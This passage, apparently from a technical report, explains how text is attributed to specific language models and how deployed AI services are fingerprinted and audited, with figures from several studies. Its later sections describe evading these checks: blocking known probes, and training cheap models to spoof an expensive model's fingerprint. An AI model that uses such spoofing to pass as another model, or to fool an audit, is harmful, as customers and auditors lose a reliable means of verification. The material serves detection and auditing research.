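where KL(r, p) is the divergence between the true source and p. If the text came from Kimi, and Kimi's writing diverged from Claude's by 0.10 nats per token and from GPT's by 0.15, Claude would gain 0.05 nats on GPT with every token. About 100 words would be enough for odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of Claude, and every further paragraph would make the wrong answer look more certain.

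The unlisted source can also be a person. A classifier trained only on text from models will attribute human text to one of them, so it makes sense to run an AI-text detector first.

### How a method can answer "none of these"

The simplest rule is to reject a text when the classifier's highest probability falls below a threshold. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) tested this rule on images. The researchers trained a classifier on 17 image generators, held out ten others, and repeated this with five random splits. They set the threshold so that the classifier accepted 95% of images from generators in its training set. The classifier gave an image from one of these generators higher confidence than an image from a held-out generator about 90% of the time.

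The results behind that average varied widely. Fine-tuned versions of a known generator were the hardest to reject. The method also mostly failed to reject Midjourney 6 when Midjourney 7 was among the known generators, and likewise DALL·E 3 and Grok-2. A threshold set in this way limits how many texts from known sources the method wrongly rejects, but not how many texts from unknown sources it accepts.

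Another approach is to compare the text with writing by unrelated sources. Ko and colleagues did this in a version of ATLAS with three candidates (GPT, Claude and Gemini), using texts by Mistral and Llama as the unrelated writing. They standardised each candidate's score:

z = (score of the text − average score of unrelated texts) / standard deviation of those scores

Suppose a text scores 0.30 for Claude and 0.35 for GPT. If unrelated texts average 0.20 for Claude and 0.33 for GPT, both with a standard deviation of 0.04, the standardised scores are 2.5 for Claude and 0.5 for GPT. Claude now has the higher score because almost any text scores high for GPT. The impostors method for human authors makes a similar comparison. Ko and colleagues used the standardised scores only to choose between the three families, but an investigator could also leave a text unattributed if unrelated texts often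 reach its highest standardised score.

Ko and colleagues rejected a text if none of the models that ATLAS had fitted to the candidates' writing predicted it better than the original open model did. Unlike softmax, this rule takes account of how well the best candidate fits. Its weakness is that the fitted models also learn habits that most chatbots share, so one of them may predict an unlisted chatbot's text better than the original model does, and the rule would then fail to reject it.

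A classifier can also have an "unknown" category, trained on texts from models outside the list. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026), another study of images, notes that this helps avoid overconfident errors, but that work on the approach has focused on telling known generators apart rather than on difficult new ones. An "unknown" category trained on texts from Falcon and Granite may miss texts from a new model that writes like Claude.

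The investigator can test any rule by leaving whole models off the list, one at a time, and recording how often the method rejects text from each one. The omitted models should include the candidates' closest relatives, since the image study suggests that they cause most of the errors.

### Naming a model without a list

An investigator can avoid drawing up a list by asking a frontier model to name the source. Desai and colleagues tested this approach with their 34 models from 11 labs, released between September 2024 and October 2026. All the models wrote from the same 25 story prompts, 25 news topics and 25 briefs for op-eds. The researchers prompted each of the five detectors to list a text's revealing features with quotations, weigh them against each other, name the developer, family and version, and state its confidence. The detectors had no web access, tools or writing samples.

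The first two columns of figures show how often each detector named the right lab, and the other columns show how often a given answer was right.

| Detector | Texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Texts by the other eight labs | Right when answering "Anthropic" | Right when answering "OpenAI" | Right when naming one of the other eight labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 50.6% | 38.7% | 79.0% |
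| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 41.5% | 33.1% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 36.2% | 33.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 36.8% | 13.7% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 17.4% | 6.4% | 14.3% |

The three best detectors recognised almost every text by the three largest labs, but they also attributed most of the other texts to those labs. The weaker two answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for 93% and 99% of all texts. Doing without a list therefore doesn't solve the problem of the unlisted source, because the detector still mostly names the models most familiar to it. In this collection, an answer such as "Mistral" from Fable 5.2 was much better evidence than "Claude".

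The detectors' explanations show that they associated GPT with hedged claims and aphorisms, Claude with dry wit, quiet endings and spaces around dashes, and Gemini with intensifiers, invented quotations and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. An editor or a word processor can easily change the punctuation, which would remove some of this evidence.

Fable 5.2 named the correct version for one of 1,792 texts by 2026 models. This was typical, because the detectors tended to name an older model from the same lab. Language made little difference. Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 47.4% of op-eds in seven languages other than English, compared with 49.1% of those in English.

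### Almost none of the texts were short

The study's title says that one text is enough, but most of the texts were long, with medians of about 2,000 words for stories, 1,000 for op-eds and 870 for news articles. Desai and colleagues report accuracy by length only for texts by models from the three largest labs.

| Length in words | Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
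| Under 500 | 29 | 100% | 100% | 96.6% |
| 500–999 | 301 | 99.3% | 97.7% | 94.7% |
| 1,000–1,499 | 355 | 100% | 97.7% | 99.2% |
| 1,500 or more | 288 | 100% | 97.9% | 99.0% |

Only 29 texts had fewer than 500 words, so even a detector that made no mistakes on them could have a true error rate as high as 10%. Fable 5.2 made two errors in the whole set, on texts of 521 and 525 words, which is too few to reveal a trend. The results give no reason to think that 500 words are too few to recognise text from the three largest labs, but we can infer very little from them about a 150-word email. They also exclude the eight labs whose texts the detectors usually got wrong.

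The stated confidence doesn't help much either. It applies to the whole answer, including the version, so it is far below the accuracy for the lab. Fable 5.2's stated confidence was between 0.40 and 0.50 for 573 of these texts, and the lab was right every time. Since this analysis also covers only the three largest labs, it can't show whether a low confidence would have indicated an unfamiliar source.

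### Human authors and familiarity

Desai and colleagues also asked models to name the human author of a single text, and those results show more clearly when an answer can be trusted. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, although the reviewers' identities had never been public. It named the right author for 32% of recently published stories and the right username for 31% of Reddit comments of at least 200 words. It did better on longer texts, naming the right author for 43.3% of the 30 stories over 4,000 words but only 13.8% of the 29 stories under 500 words.

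The models' familiarity with the author mattered more than the length of the text. To measure familiarity, the researchers gave the models only a person's name and asked for a rating from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of the reviews by people it rated 0. On Reddit, its accuracy was 2% for accounts with no activity in the forum over the previous year and 69% for accounts with more than 500 posts and comments.

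Adding the public list of 3,672 ICML reviewers to the prompt and requiring an answer from it raised the model's accuracy in naming the reviewer from 55.4% to 76.1% on a sample of 2,000 reviews. However, reviewers could opt out of the list, and people who were not on it wrote about 16% of these reviews, so every name the model gave for those reviews was wrong.

How often a model declines to answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. The main prompt told the models to give their best answer even when unsure. On a sample of 500 peer reviews and 500 Reddit comments, it led Fable 5.2 to name someone 922 times, and 315 of the names were right. A short prompt that only asked who wrote the text produced 590 names, of which 285 were right. The short prompt halved the number of wrong names, from 607 to 305, while producing only 30 fewer right ones. An investigator who cares more about avoiding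 false accusations than missed identifications shouldn't press the model for an answer.

Repeating the question also helps identify which answers are likely to be right. In five runs on 1,240 Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the same username every time for 404 of them. Of those 404 answers, 310 (77%) were right, compared with about 30% of answers from a single run. On recent public texts, answers that Fable 5.2 gave with a stated confidence of at least 25% were right 87% of the time.

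These checks rely on wrong answers being guesses, but some wrong answers have a better basis. Opus 5.5 could imitate some Reddit users well enough that it later attributed the imitations to them. This worked for 45% of the accounts that it rated as familiar and had recognised from real comments. A text in someone else's style can therefore produce an answer that is confident, repeatable and wrong, and this also happens with text in another model's style.

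### Distillation as a source of confident errors

The detectors probably made many of their errors on texts from smaller labs' models because they were unfamiliar with those models. When the detectors attributed an open model's text to Claude, their explanations usually mentioned few of the traits that distinguish Claude, which suggests that "Claude" was a default answer.

It can't explain the errors on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Fable 5.2 recognised 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6 as Moonshot's, but none of those by K3, which came out three months after K2.6. It attributed nearly all of the K3 texts to Claude, as it did those by Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Similarly, it recognised 89% of texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B but 1% of those by Qwen3.8 27B, most of which it attributed to GPT.

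The likely reason is distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher and picks up its style. Desai and colleagues cite a joint advisory in which US agencies reported that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. They also cite Anthropic's reports of a Moonshot campaign against Claude from May to July 2026 and a 17-day Zhipu campaign in June and July. Kimi K3 appeared in July and GLM-5.3 in August.

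To check whether the resemblance was real, the researchers measured it with Burrows's Delta, using 150 common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. The more a model's writing resembled Claude's rather than GPT's, the more often the detectors attributed its texts to Claude (a correlation of 0.85). The detectors were therefore probably not guessing when they named Claude as the source of Kimi K3's texts.

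Another explanation is that recent models from many labs have adopted the same dense style. When Desai and colleagues removed the effect of six measures of density, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model in all three kinds of writing. But Kimi K3's shift towards Claude shrank to 48% of its original size, so about half of it may reflect a general trend. The shifts of the Qwen and MiniMax models towards GPT hardly changed.

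### What ATLAS found in distilled and deployed models

Ko and colleagues tested whether attribution can identify a student's teacher. They took six public models whose developers state which model each was distilled from, had each write about 2,000 short texts, and ran the three-candidate version of ATLAS on the texts. They then did the same with seven widely used models whose developers report no teacher, and with two older, smaller models for comparison.

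| Model | Rejected | Closest to GPT | Closest to Claude | Closest to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student of GPT (based on Qwen3-8B) | 11% | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Student of GPT (Llama-3.1-8B) | 30% | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Student of Claude (Qwen3.5-27B) | 2% | 6% | 93% | 1% |
| Student of Claude (Qwen3.5-4B) | 8% | 23% | 76% | 1% |
| Student of Gemini (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | 0.6% | 13% | 11% | 76% |
| Student of Gemini (Qwen3-8B) | 1.5% | 31% | 6% | 63% |
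| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.1% | 15% | 85% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.2% | 32% | 64% | 5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 15% | 85% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7-Turbo | 0.1% | 6% | 94% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.2% | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.4% | 42% | 28% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.1% | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct | 75% | 38% | 19% | 44% |
| Falcon3-7B-Instruct | 68% | 41% | 23% | 36% |

ATLAS attributed most texts by each student to its actual teacher. The student's base model made little difference, since ATLAS attributed most texts by both of GPT's students to GPT, although one student started from Qwen and the other from Llama.

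The rejection rule should have rejected every text from the seven deployed models, since none of them was on the list, but it rejected at most 0.4%. An investigator who relied on it would have confidently attributed most Kimi K2.6 texts to Claude. Even for Falcon3 and Granite, the rule failed to reject a quarter to a third of the texts.

A model's rejection rate probably depends more on how closely its writing resembles that of current chatbots in general than on distillation. ATLAS rejected 30% of the texts by a known student of GPT but only 0.1% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has no reported teacher in the study, so a low rate should not be treated as a sign of distillation. A stricter threshold might help, but it would also reject more texts that do come from the candidates.

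### Students can still be told apart from their teachers

These results are compatible with those of Modarres and colleagues, whose classifier distinguished students from their teachers with 75% to nearly 100% accuracy. That classifier had samples of both the student and the teacher, so it could use whatever differences remained between them. ATLAS's only candidates were GPT, Claude and Gemini, so its results could only show which of the three was closest to Kimi.

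Kimi K2.6 appears in both of the studies that lacked such samples, and the results show how much the available answers matter. ATLAS attributed 85% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude. Fable 5.2, which could name any lab and had knowledge of Moonshot's earlier models, attributed 77% to Moonshot. The two studies used different texts, but a model can clearly resemble Claude more than GPT or Gemini and still be recognisable in its own right.

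This is less certain for Kimi K3. By the Delta measure of Desai and colleagues, K3 and most of the other new open models were 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest model by one of the large labs. Two random halves of one model's texts were about 0.20 apart, so common words and punctuation barely separate the new models from their nearest matches. A method that uses more of the text could do better.

An investigator who suspects that Claude wrote a text can measure how well a method distinguishes Claude's writing from that of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. If the method can't distinguish them, the investigator can conclude only that the text came from Claude or a model that writes like it.

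### What resemblance shows about training

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether one lab trained its model on another's outputs. A strong resemblance is a reason to look further, but several histories could produce it:

- The lab trained the model directly on the other model's answers.
- It trained on the outputs of a third model that had itself learned from the suspected teacher.
- It trained on web pages that happened to contain a lot of the other model's writing. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that machines wrote 31% of the text in a filtered sample of the web from August 2026.
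- Both labs aimed for the same style, or used similar training data.

The choice of candidates adds to the uncertainty. Besides the models in the table, Ko and colleagues tested Grok-4.7 and four open models, and all five came out closest to GPT. The share matched to GPT was 92% for Grok-4.7 but only 59% for Solar-Open2, and a majority that small could easily come from habits common to many chatbots.

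A better comparison is between the student and the same model before the suspected training. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) uses the student's original base model as a reference, which helps separate what the student already had from what it learned from the teacher. It also notes that most leading models may already have learned from each other, so clean test examples are hard to find. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) notes that the earlier version may be unavailable, and that mistakenly using a version from after the distillation can hide the effect. Its method, SCOUT, needs only the current outputs of the student and the possible teachers. It abstains unless one teacher's grammatical patterns are unusually close to the student's compared with the rest of the pool.

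A watermark that the teacher's owner planted in advance is stronger evidence than a similar style. Two labs could independently produce models with the same dry wit, but they are very unlikely to arrive at the same secret pattern. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) trained students on the outputs of two watermarked models and detected the watermark in 79% and 81% of the students' texts, compared with about 1.3% of texts by similar students trained on unmarked outputs.

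A text written by a student model is still not a text by its teacher. If a competition bans Claude and a contestant used Kimi K3, it is wrong to attribute the contestant's text to Claude, however much K3 learned from Claude.

### Testing one suspected model

Often the question concerns a single model, as when a colleague alleges that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote an op-ed. For this kind of verification, the investigator needs a score that is higher when the suspected model is the source. It could be the standardised ATLAS score or the output of a classifier trained on "Opus 5.5" and "everything else". The threshold for a positive result can then come from texts of known origin:

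1. Generate texts with the suspected model that match the questioned one in length, genre, language and likely editing.
2. Collect equally similar texts from other plausible sources, including earlier versions, models from other labs, known or suspected students, and people.
3. Decide what false positive rate is acceptable, and set the threshold so that no more than this share of the other texts scores above it.
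4. Measure the detection rate and the false positive rate again on new texts that played no part in choosing the threshold.
5. Report the false positive rate for each of the other sources as well as the average.

The last step matters because an average can hide a serious weakness. If the method wrongly attributes 40% of the texts from one other source to the suspect but makes no mistakes on the remaining 19, its average false positive rate is 2%. That figure would be badly misleading if the one source were Kimi K3 and the real author had used it.

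Length matters because scores vary more in short texts. Suppose the score is an average over tokens, and a threshold gives 2% false positives on 1,000-word texts. If all the variation comes from chance differences between tokens, scores on 150-word texts will vary 2.6 times as much, and the same threshold will give about 21% false positives. A threshold is therefore valid only for texts about as long as those used to set it.

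The number of test texts limits how low a false positive rate the investigator can claim. If none of 150 texts from other sources scores above the threshold, the true rate could still be about 2%. To claim a rate of 0.1%, the investigator needs about 3,000 such texts with no false positives.

### Why half of the positives can be wrong

Suppose a test detects 98% of the suspected model's texts and wrongly flags 2% of other texts. An organisation runs it on 1,000 submissions, of which 20 came from the suspected model. On average, the test flags 19.6 of those 20 and 2% of the other 980, which is also 19.6. Half of the flagged submissions are therefore false positives.

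The result depends on how common the suspected source is:

| Texts by the suspected model in 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged texts that are the suspect's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 490 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 98 | 18 | 84% |
| 20 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 9% |

In the study by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 was right only 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic". All of the texts it wrongly attributed to Anthropic came from the eight smaller labs, which produced 62% of the collection. If the smaller labs had produced 10% of the texts and the three large labs 30% each, an answer of "Anthropic" would have been right about 94% of the time with the same error rates. An investigator who quotes either figure has to say which mixture of sources it assumes.

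### Reporting a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio keeps the strength of the evidence separate from assumptions about how common the source is. For a positive result, it is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, here 0.98 / 0.02 = 49. The reader can then combine it with the starting odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

With 20 texts in 1,000, the odds before the test are 1 to 49, so a positive result raises them to 1 to 1. Reaching a probability of 95% from the same odds would take a likelihood ratio of about 930. If the test still detected 98% of the suspect's texts, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

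The starting odds often come from evidence other than the wording. If records show that the contributor had access to only two chatbots, the odds might start near 1 to 1, and a ratio of 49 would bring the probability to 98%. The analyst may not know about such records, and an editor or a court is usually better able to weigh them.

The exact score gives more information than a positive or negative result. Suppose 8% of the suspected model's test texts score just above the threshold, along with 0.8% of texts from other sources. A questioned text in that range has a likelihood ratio of 10. Much higher scores might occur in 30% of the suspected model's texts and 0.1% of the others, which gives a ratio of 300. Texts in both ranges count as positive, but the evidence is 30 times stronger in the higher range.

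Sometimes no text from another source scores as high as the questioned one, so the ratio looks infinite. But with 500 texts from other sources, the true share that score that high could still be 0.6%. If 30% of the suspect's texts score that high, the data support a ratio of at most about 50 (30% / 0.6%).

The ratio also depends on which alternative model Claude is compared with. The same op-ed might be 300 times as probable under Claude as under GPT, but only 1.2 times as probable under Claude as under Kimi K3. A report should give these ratios separately, because an average would obscure the one comparison that could clear the contributor. It could state, for example: "A score this high is about 300 times as likely if Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the op-ed as if GPT-6.1 Sol did. The test could not distinguish Opus 5.5 from Kimi K3. We tested both comparisons on unedited op-eds of 900 to 1,100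 words."

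## Identifying a model by sending it questions

An investigator who can query the suspected system can choose what text to collect. A question or task sent to a system in order to identify it is a probe, and the main cost is now the number of probes. (An investigator can also give an agent tasks to carry out, but the methods here need only written answers.)

Suppose a service runs either model A or model B. When asked for its training cutoff date, A answers "April 2023" 90% of the time and B 5% of the time. If the service runs A, each answer provides 2.4 nats of evidence on average, so three are enough for odds of about 1,000 to 1. The choice between "all" and "the" in the earlier example had to occur about 1,650 times to provide that much evidence. Questions require fewer samples because an investigator can pick the prompts on which the models' KL divergence is largest, while the models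 nearly agree on most of the words in found text.

Repeating one question is less informative than this calculation suggests, because a hidden instruction that changes the first answer will probably change the others too. Asking different questions is safer. Probing identifies only the model the service runs now, so attributing an op-ed to that model also requires evidence that the service produced the op-ed while running the same model.

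### Three questions about a service

Suppose a company sells access to Llama 3.1 8B but actually runs a version that someone has fine-tuned on medical text. An investigator could ask three questions:

- Which model is this? (The medical version.)
- Is it the model advertised? (No.)
- Does it descend from another model? (Yes, from Llama 3.1 8B.)

The second question needs a test that detects the fine-tuning, and the third needs one that gives the same result despite it, so a method that works well for one question can be useless for the other.

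### How LLMmap works

LLMmap answers the first question. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, looked for probes that different models answer differently, but that any one model answers in much the same way whatever its settings. From about 50 candidates, they built up a set by repeatedly adding the probe that raised accuracy most. The final eight ask about or consist of:

- who created the model
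- which model it is exactly
- the size of its training dataset
- its data cutoff date
- how to build a bomb
- whether climate change is a pressing global issue
- whether 9/11 was real
- a greeting in a mixture of French, English and Spanish

Asking a model for its name is unreliable. SOLAR, a model from Upstage, identified itself as GPT-3, and Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini identified itself as GPT-4. Only one model in the study correctly gave its exact version. A wrong answer still helps identify a model if the model gives it consistently. A question about bombs also helps because models phrase their refusals differently.

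The identification has three steps:

1. Send the eight probes to the service and record the answers.
2. Use an embedding model to convert each probe and its answer into lists of numbers.
3. Feed all eight pairs into a small neural network, which names one of 42 model versions.

To train the network, the researchers collected answers from each model under 75 different configurations. They varied the sampling settings and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). Some configurations also added retrieved documents or told the model to reason step by step. The researchers tested the network on system prompts and settings that were not in the training data.

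LLMmap identified the correct version 95.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for guessing. Accuracy was about 90% with just the first three probes and levelled off after eight. Llama 3 70B was the hardest to identify, at about 85%, mainly because LLMmap confused it with closely related models such as Smaug, a fine-tuned version.

Those figures are for closed-set attribution. A second version of LLMmap stores a fingerprint for each model, a numerical summary of its answers, so an investigator can add models without retraining the network. It was right 91% of the time for models used in training and 81% for models added later. To handle models with no stored fingerprint, a further classifier decided whether a model was known or new. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

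### Eight answers in words

The released LLMmap software cuts each answer to 650 characters, according to *Beyond QA Matching* (2026). Eight answers therefore total at most 5,200 characters, or about 1,000 words, and the first three total fewer than 400 words.

Pasquini and colleagues also tested sets of 30 everyday prompts chosen at random, such as a request for a film recommendation. These could also reach 90% accuracy, but they needed many more answers. If all 30 answers were necessary, they would total up to 3,700 words, ten times as much as for the three best probes. This is the fairest comparison with found text, which is more like the everyday answers.

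Identifying a model from existing text doesn't always take more words than sending it questions. ATLAS recognised five model families from texts of 90 to 220 words, but telling apart 42 versions is much harder. Fable 5.2 named the exact version for 10.7% of texts that were typically 900 to 2,000 words long. LLMmap reached 95.3% with no more text in total, using answers to eight chosen questions, but it had the advantage of reference samples and a closed list of possible models.

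The number of probes also excludes the reference answers that must be collected beforehand. With 75 configurations and eight probes, LLMmap needs 600 of these answers from each candidate model.

### Probes that suit the service

A shopping assistant may refuse to discuss bombs or 9/11. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, ran LLMmap's eight probes through a filter that checks whether a question is on topic, for 18 different assistants. The filter rejected 133 of the 144 combinations. Their own method, AdaptPrint, fits its questions to the service:

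1. A separate language model writes a question on the service's subject that leads to one natural line of reasoning. A request for a poem would get different answers even from the same model, and a simple factual question would get nearly the same answer from every model.
2. The investigator puts the question to the service and to every candidate, and compares the answers.
3. Each candidate receives the opening of the service's answer and continues it. The investigator compares the continuations with what the service actually wrote, using three different starting points.
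4. The investigator asks the service a follow-up question, and puts it to the candidates along with the service's first answer.
5. The candidate with the most similar answers overall, in both meaning and wording, is the result.

Steps 3 and 4 help because the service's hidden instructions shaped its first answer. A candidate that reads this answer is likely to write similarly, even though the investigator never sees the instructions.

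Each question takes two queries to the service. With one question, AdaptPrint picked the right model out of 27 for 56–66% of the services, and with three questions (six queries) it reached 80.6%. LLMmap reached 36.6% in the same test.

Part of LLMmap's problem was that Li and colleagues had collected its reference answers under a single general system prompt. When they used reference answers collected under the other system prompts in the test and reduced the list to 12 candidates, LLMmap's accuracy rose to 57.4% and AdaptPrint's to 87.0%. An investigator who uses fixed probes should collect reference answers under many plausible system prompts, including long ones written for the same kind of service.

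### Is it the model advertised?

A provider may quantize a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save money, or may add a watermark without telling customers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of whether a service's answers have the same distribution as those of a reference copy:

1. Send the same prompts repeatedly to the service and to the reference model.
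2. For each prompt, compare the answers in pairs. The similarity of two answers is the share of positions at which they have the same token.
3. Calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which equals the average similarity of two reference answers, plus the average similarity of two service answers, minus twice the average similarity of a reference answer and a service answer.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate. If the real MMD is higher than 95% of the shuffled values, conclude that the distributions differ.

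Suppose two reference answers match at 30% of positions on average, two service answers at 34%, and a reference answer and a service answer at 25%. The MMD is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.14. If both groups came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

The main experiment used 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten answers per prompt and at most 50 tokens per answer. With a false positive rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantized or watermarked models. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the provider has changed nothing. The test was better at detecting when a different model had been substituted. It caught every substitution except some between Llama models, which it caught about 75% of the time.

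In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a Llama model offered by one provider. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the providers that passed.

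The audit is more than two years old and shows little about what these companies serve today. A failed test also doesn't show why the answers differ. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference answers, which could be due to different sampling settings or altered weights.

Customers have no reference weights for a closed model such as Claude, but they can save a set of answers and compare later ones with it. This comparison shows whether the service has changed, but not whether it was originally the advertised model.

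The test is poorly suited to naming an unknown model. When Li and colleagues tried this with 27 candidates, it picked the right one only 7.5% of the time, often failing because several candidates got the same score.

### Telling apart settings of the same model

Sometimes an investigator needs to recognise a model together with its settings. For example, a regulator who has tested a model under one system prompt may want to know whether a company is running exactly that configuration. LLMmap is designed to ignore differences in settings, which is useful to a lab looking for copies of its model but not to such a regulator. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMmap usually identified a model as the original even after someone had removed its safety refusals.

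Their method, FLIPS, prompts a model to write a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun". Language models are bad at this. At most positions in the sequences the researchers examined, one word was at least twice as probable as the other, and the patterns depended on the model and its settings. FLIPS converts each sequence into zeros and ones, calculates 57 statistics (31 of them from a standard set of tests for random number generators), and gives them to a classifier.

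The researchers tested FLIPS on 237 configurations of 25 open models, which differed in temperature, system prompt and level of precision. FLIPS identified the exact configuration 60% of the time from eight queries, 77% from 32 and 83% from 64. A version of LLMmap trained for the same task never exceeded 33%. When FLIPS was wrong, it usually chose another configuration of the same model, and it rarely got the model itself wrong.

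Recognising an unfamiliar configuration was much harder. When the researchers left 10% of the configurations out of the reference set, FLIPS flagged 41% of the samples from those configurations as new, but only 23% of all the samples it flagged came from them. Nearly all the new configurations differed from a known one in only one setting, so there was little to distinguish them.

### Does it descend from another model?

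LLMmap is also poor at identifying which model another was derived from. *Beyond QA Matching* reports a test of 22 derived models in which LLMmap ranked the true parent first for only five.

Another way to identify a model is to measure how its answers change when the question changes slightly. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for this. It shows that, for one simplified unit of a neural network, the rate at which the output changes with the input carries at least four times as much information about the unit's weight as the output itself. The proof relies on an approximation and doesn't cover a whole language model.

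Calculating this rate, known as the gradient, requires access to the model's internals. The researchers' method, ZeroPrint, estimates it by replacing words in a prompt with others of similar meaning and measuring how much the answer changes. This is called zeroth-order fingerprinting because it uses only inputs and outputs.

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, compare such changes more directly. They start with four prompts, make four misspelled versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters, and collect ten answers to every version from both models. An embedding model converts the answers into lists of numbers, and averaging these for each prompt shows how each misspelling shifted a model's answers. The score is

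score = (1/16) × Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · (sᵢ − s̄)

where rᵢ and sᵢ are the shifts that misspelling i caused in the two models, scaled to the same length, and r̄ and s̄ are each model's average shift. Subtracting the average removes the effect that misspellings have in general. The score is high if particular misspellings push both models' answers in the same direction, as they should when one model descends from the other.

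Han and colleagues tested SetPrint on 13 source models and 149 possible descendants. SetPrint scored a true descendant higher than an unrelated model 78% of the time, compared with 72% for ZeroPrint. At a false positive rate of 1%, SetPrint detected 40% of descendants, ZeroPrint 32% and LLMmap 25%. A method with access to the models' internals detected 63%.

A positive result from SetPrint at that threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 40. A negative result has a ratio of about 0.6, which is almost no evidence that the models are unrelated.

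The table shows how much output each method can require from the suspected system. The totals are upper limits, since many answers are shorter than the maximum.

| Method | Task | Queries | Most output, in tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Name one of 42 versions | 8 | 1,300 | 95.3% correct |
| AdaptPrint | Name one of 27 models | 6 | No stated limit | 80.6% correct |
| FLIPS | Name one of 237 configurations | 32 | 16,000 | 77% correct |
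| Model Equality Testing | Detect a quantized or watermarked model | 250 | 12,500 | 77.4% detected, 5% false positives |
| SetPrint | Detect a descendant | 200 | 102,400 | 40% detected, 1% false positives |

The 102,400 tokens are about 77,000 words, the length of a novel. A few short answers can therefore be enough to identify a model from a list, but not to establish which model it was derived from.

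### Settings, updates and blocked answers

Fingerprinting is less accurate at high temperatures. Without a system prompt, FLIPS recognised 97.7% of configurations at a temperature of 0.4 but only 71.5% at 1.0. Sending more queries can recover some of the lost accuracy.

As with found text, a model update can lead to a wrong identification unless the investigator adds each new release to the reference set. Some services also send different queries to different models, so the answers may come from more than one model. Li and colleagues note that this makes fingerprinting less reliable, although two consecutive questions on one topic will often go to the same model. One precaution is to repeat the first probe at the end of the session and check whether the answer has changed noticeably.

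A provider can also block known probes. Pasquini and colleagues simulated a service that replaced any answer containing a refusal or the name of a model or its maker. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. When they switched to other kinds of questions, which the service did not block, accuracy returned to about its earlier level.

### Providers who imitate the expected answers

A dishonest provider could go further and train a cheap model to answer probes like an expensive one. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, call this fingerprint spoofing. They tested it with small open models from three families, training each to imitate a larger model from the same family. The training relied on knowing the kind of questions the test would use and how it would score the answers, but not the exact questions.

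| Test | Cheap model before training | Cheap model after training | Real expensive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 4–12% | 76–95% | 81–92% |
| Sun and colleagues' classifier | 7–29% | 59–71% | 77–99% |
| Model Equality Testing | 7–43% | 23–60% | 97–100% |

Each figure is the rate at which a model passed as the expensive one. LLMmap could hardly distinguish the imitators from the expensive model. Model Equality Testing did better, but it had accepted some cheap models a third of the time or more even before they were trained to imitate. But when the imitator came from a different family, it passed at most 6% of the time with LLMmap and more than 95% of the time with Sun and colleagues' classifier.

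Designers of fingerprinting tests have responded to evasion in general, though not to this attack. Richardeau and colleagues assume an honest provider and compare fingerprints to licence plates, which are useful even though criminals can forge them. They suggest that if a provider sends the probes to a substitute system, that system's fingerprint can be added to the reference set. This works only if the investigator knows about the substitute and can tell it apart from the real model.

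Pasquini and colleagues argue that a tester can draw fresh probes from ordinary requests, which a provider can't distinguish from normal use. This would make the test hard to detect, but an imitator doesn't need to detect it to pass. In Sun and colleagues' spoofing experiment, the classifier used ordinary conversation prompts, and the imitators still passed most of the time. However, the imitators knew which collection the prompts came from, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a small model can't imitate a large one on every kind of question. A tester should therefore use varied prompts from sources that the provider can't predict.

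Testing ability may be a better defence, because the imitators copied the expensive models' answers without gaining their skills. On a set of school maths problems, Google's small Gemma model scored 9% after being trained to imitate a larger model, which scored 50%. The gap was much narrower for Microsoft's Phi-3 models, at 78% and 86%, so an ability test needs problems that the cheaper model is known to fail.

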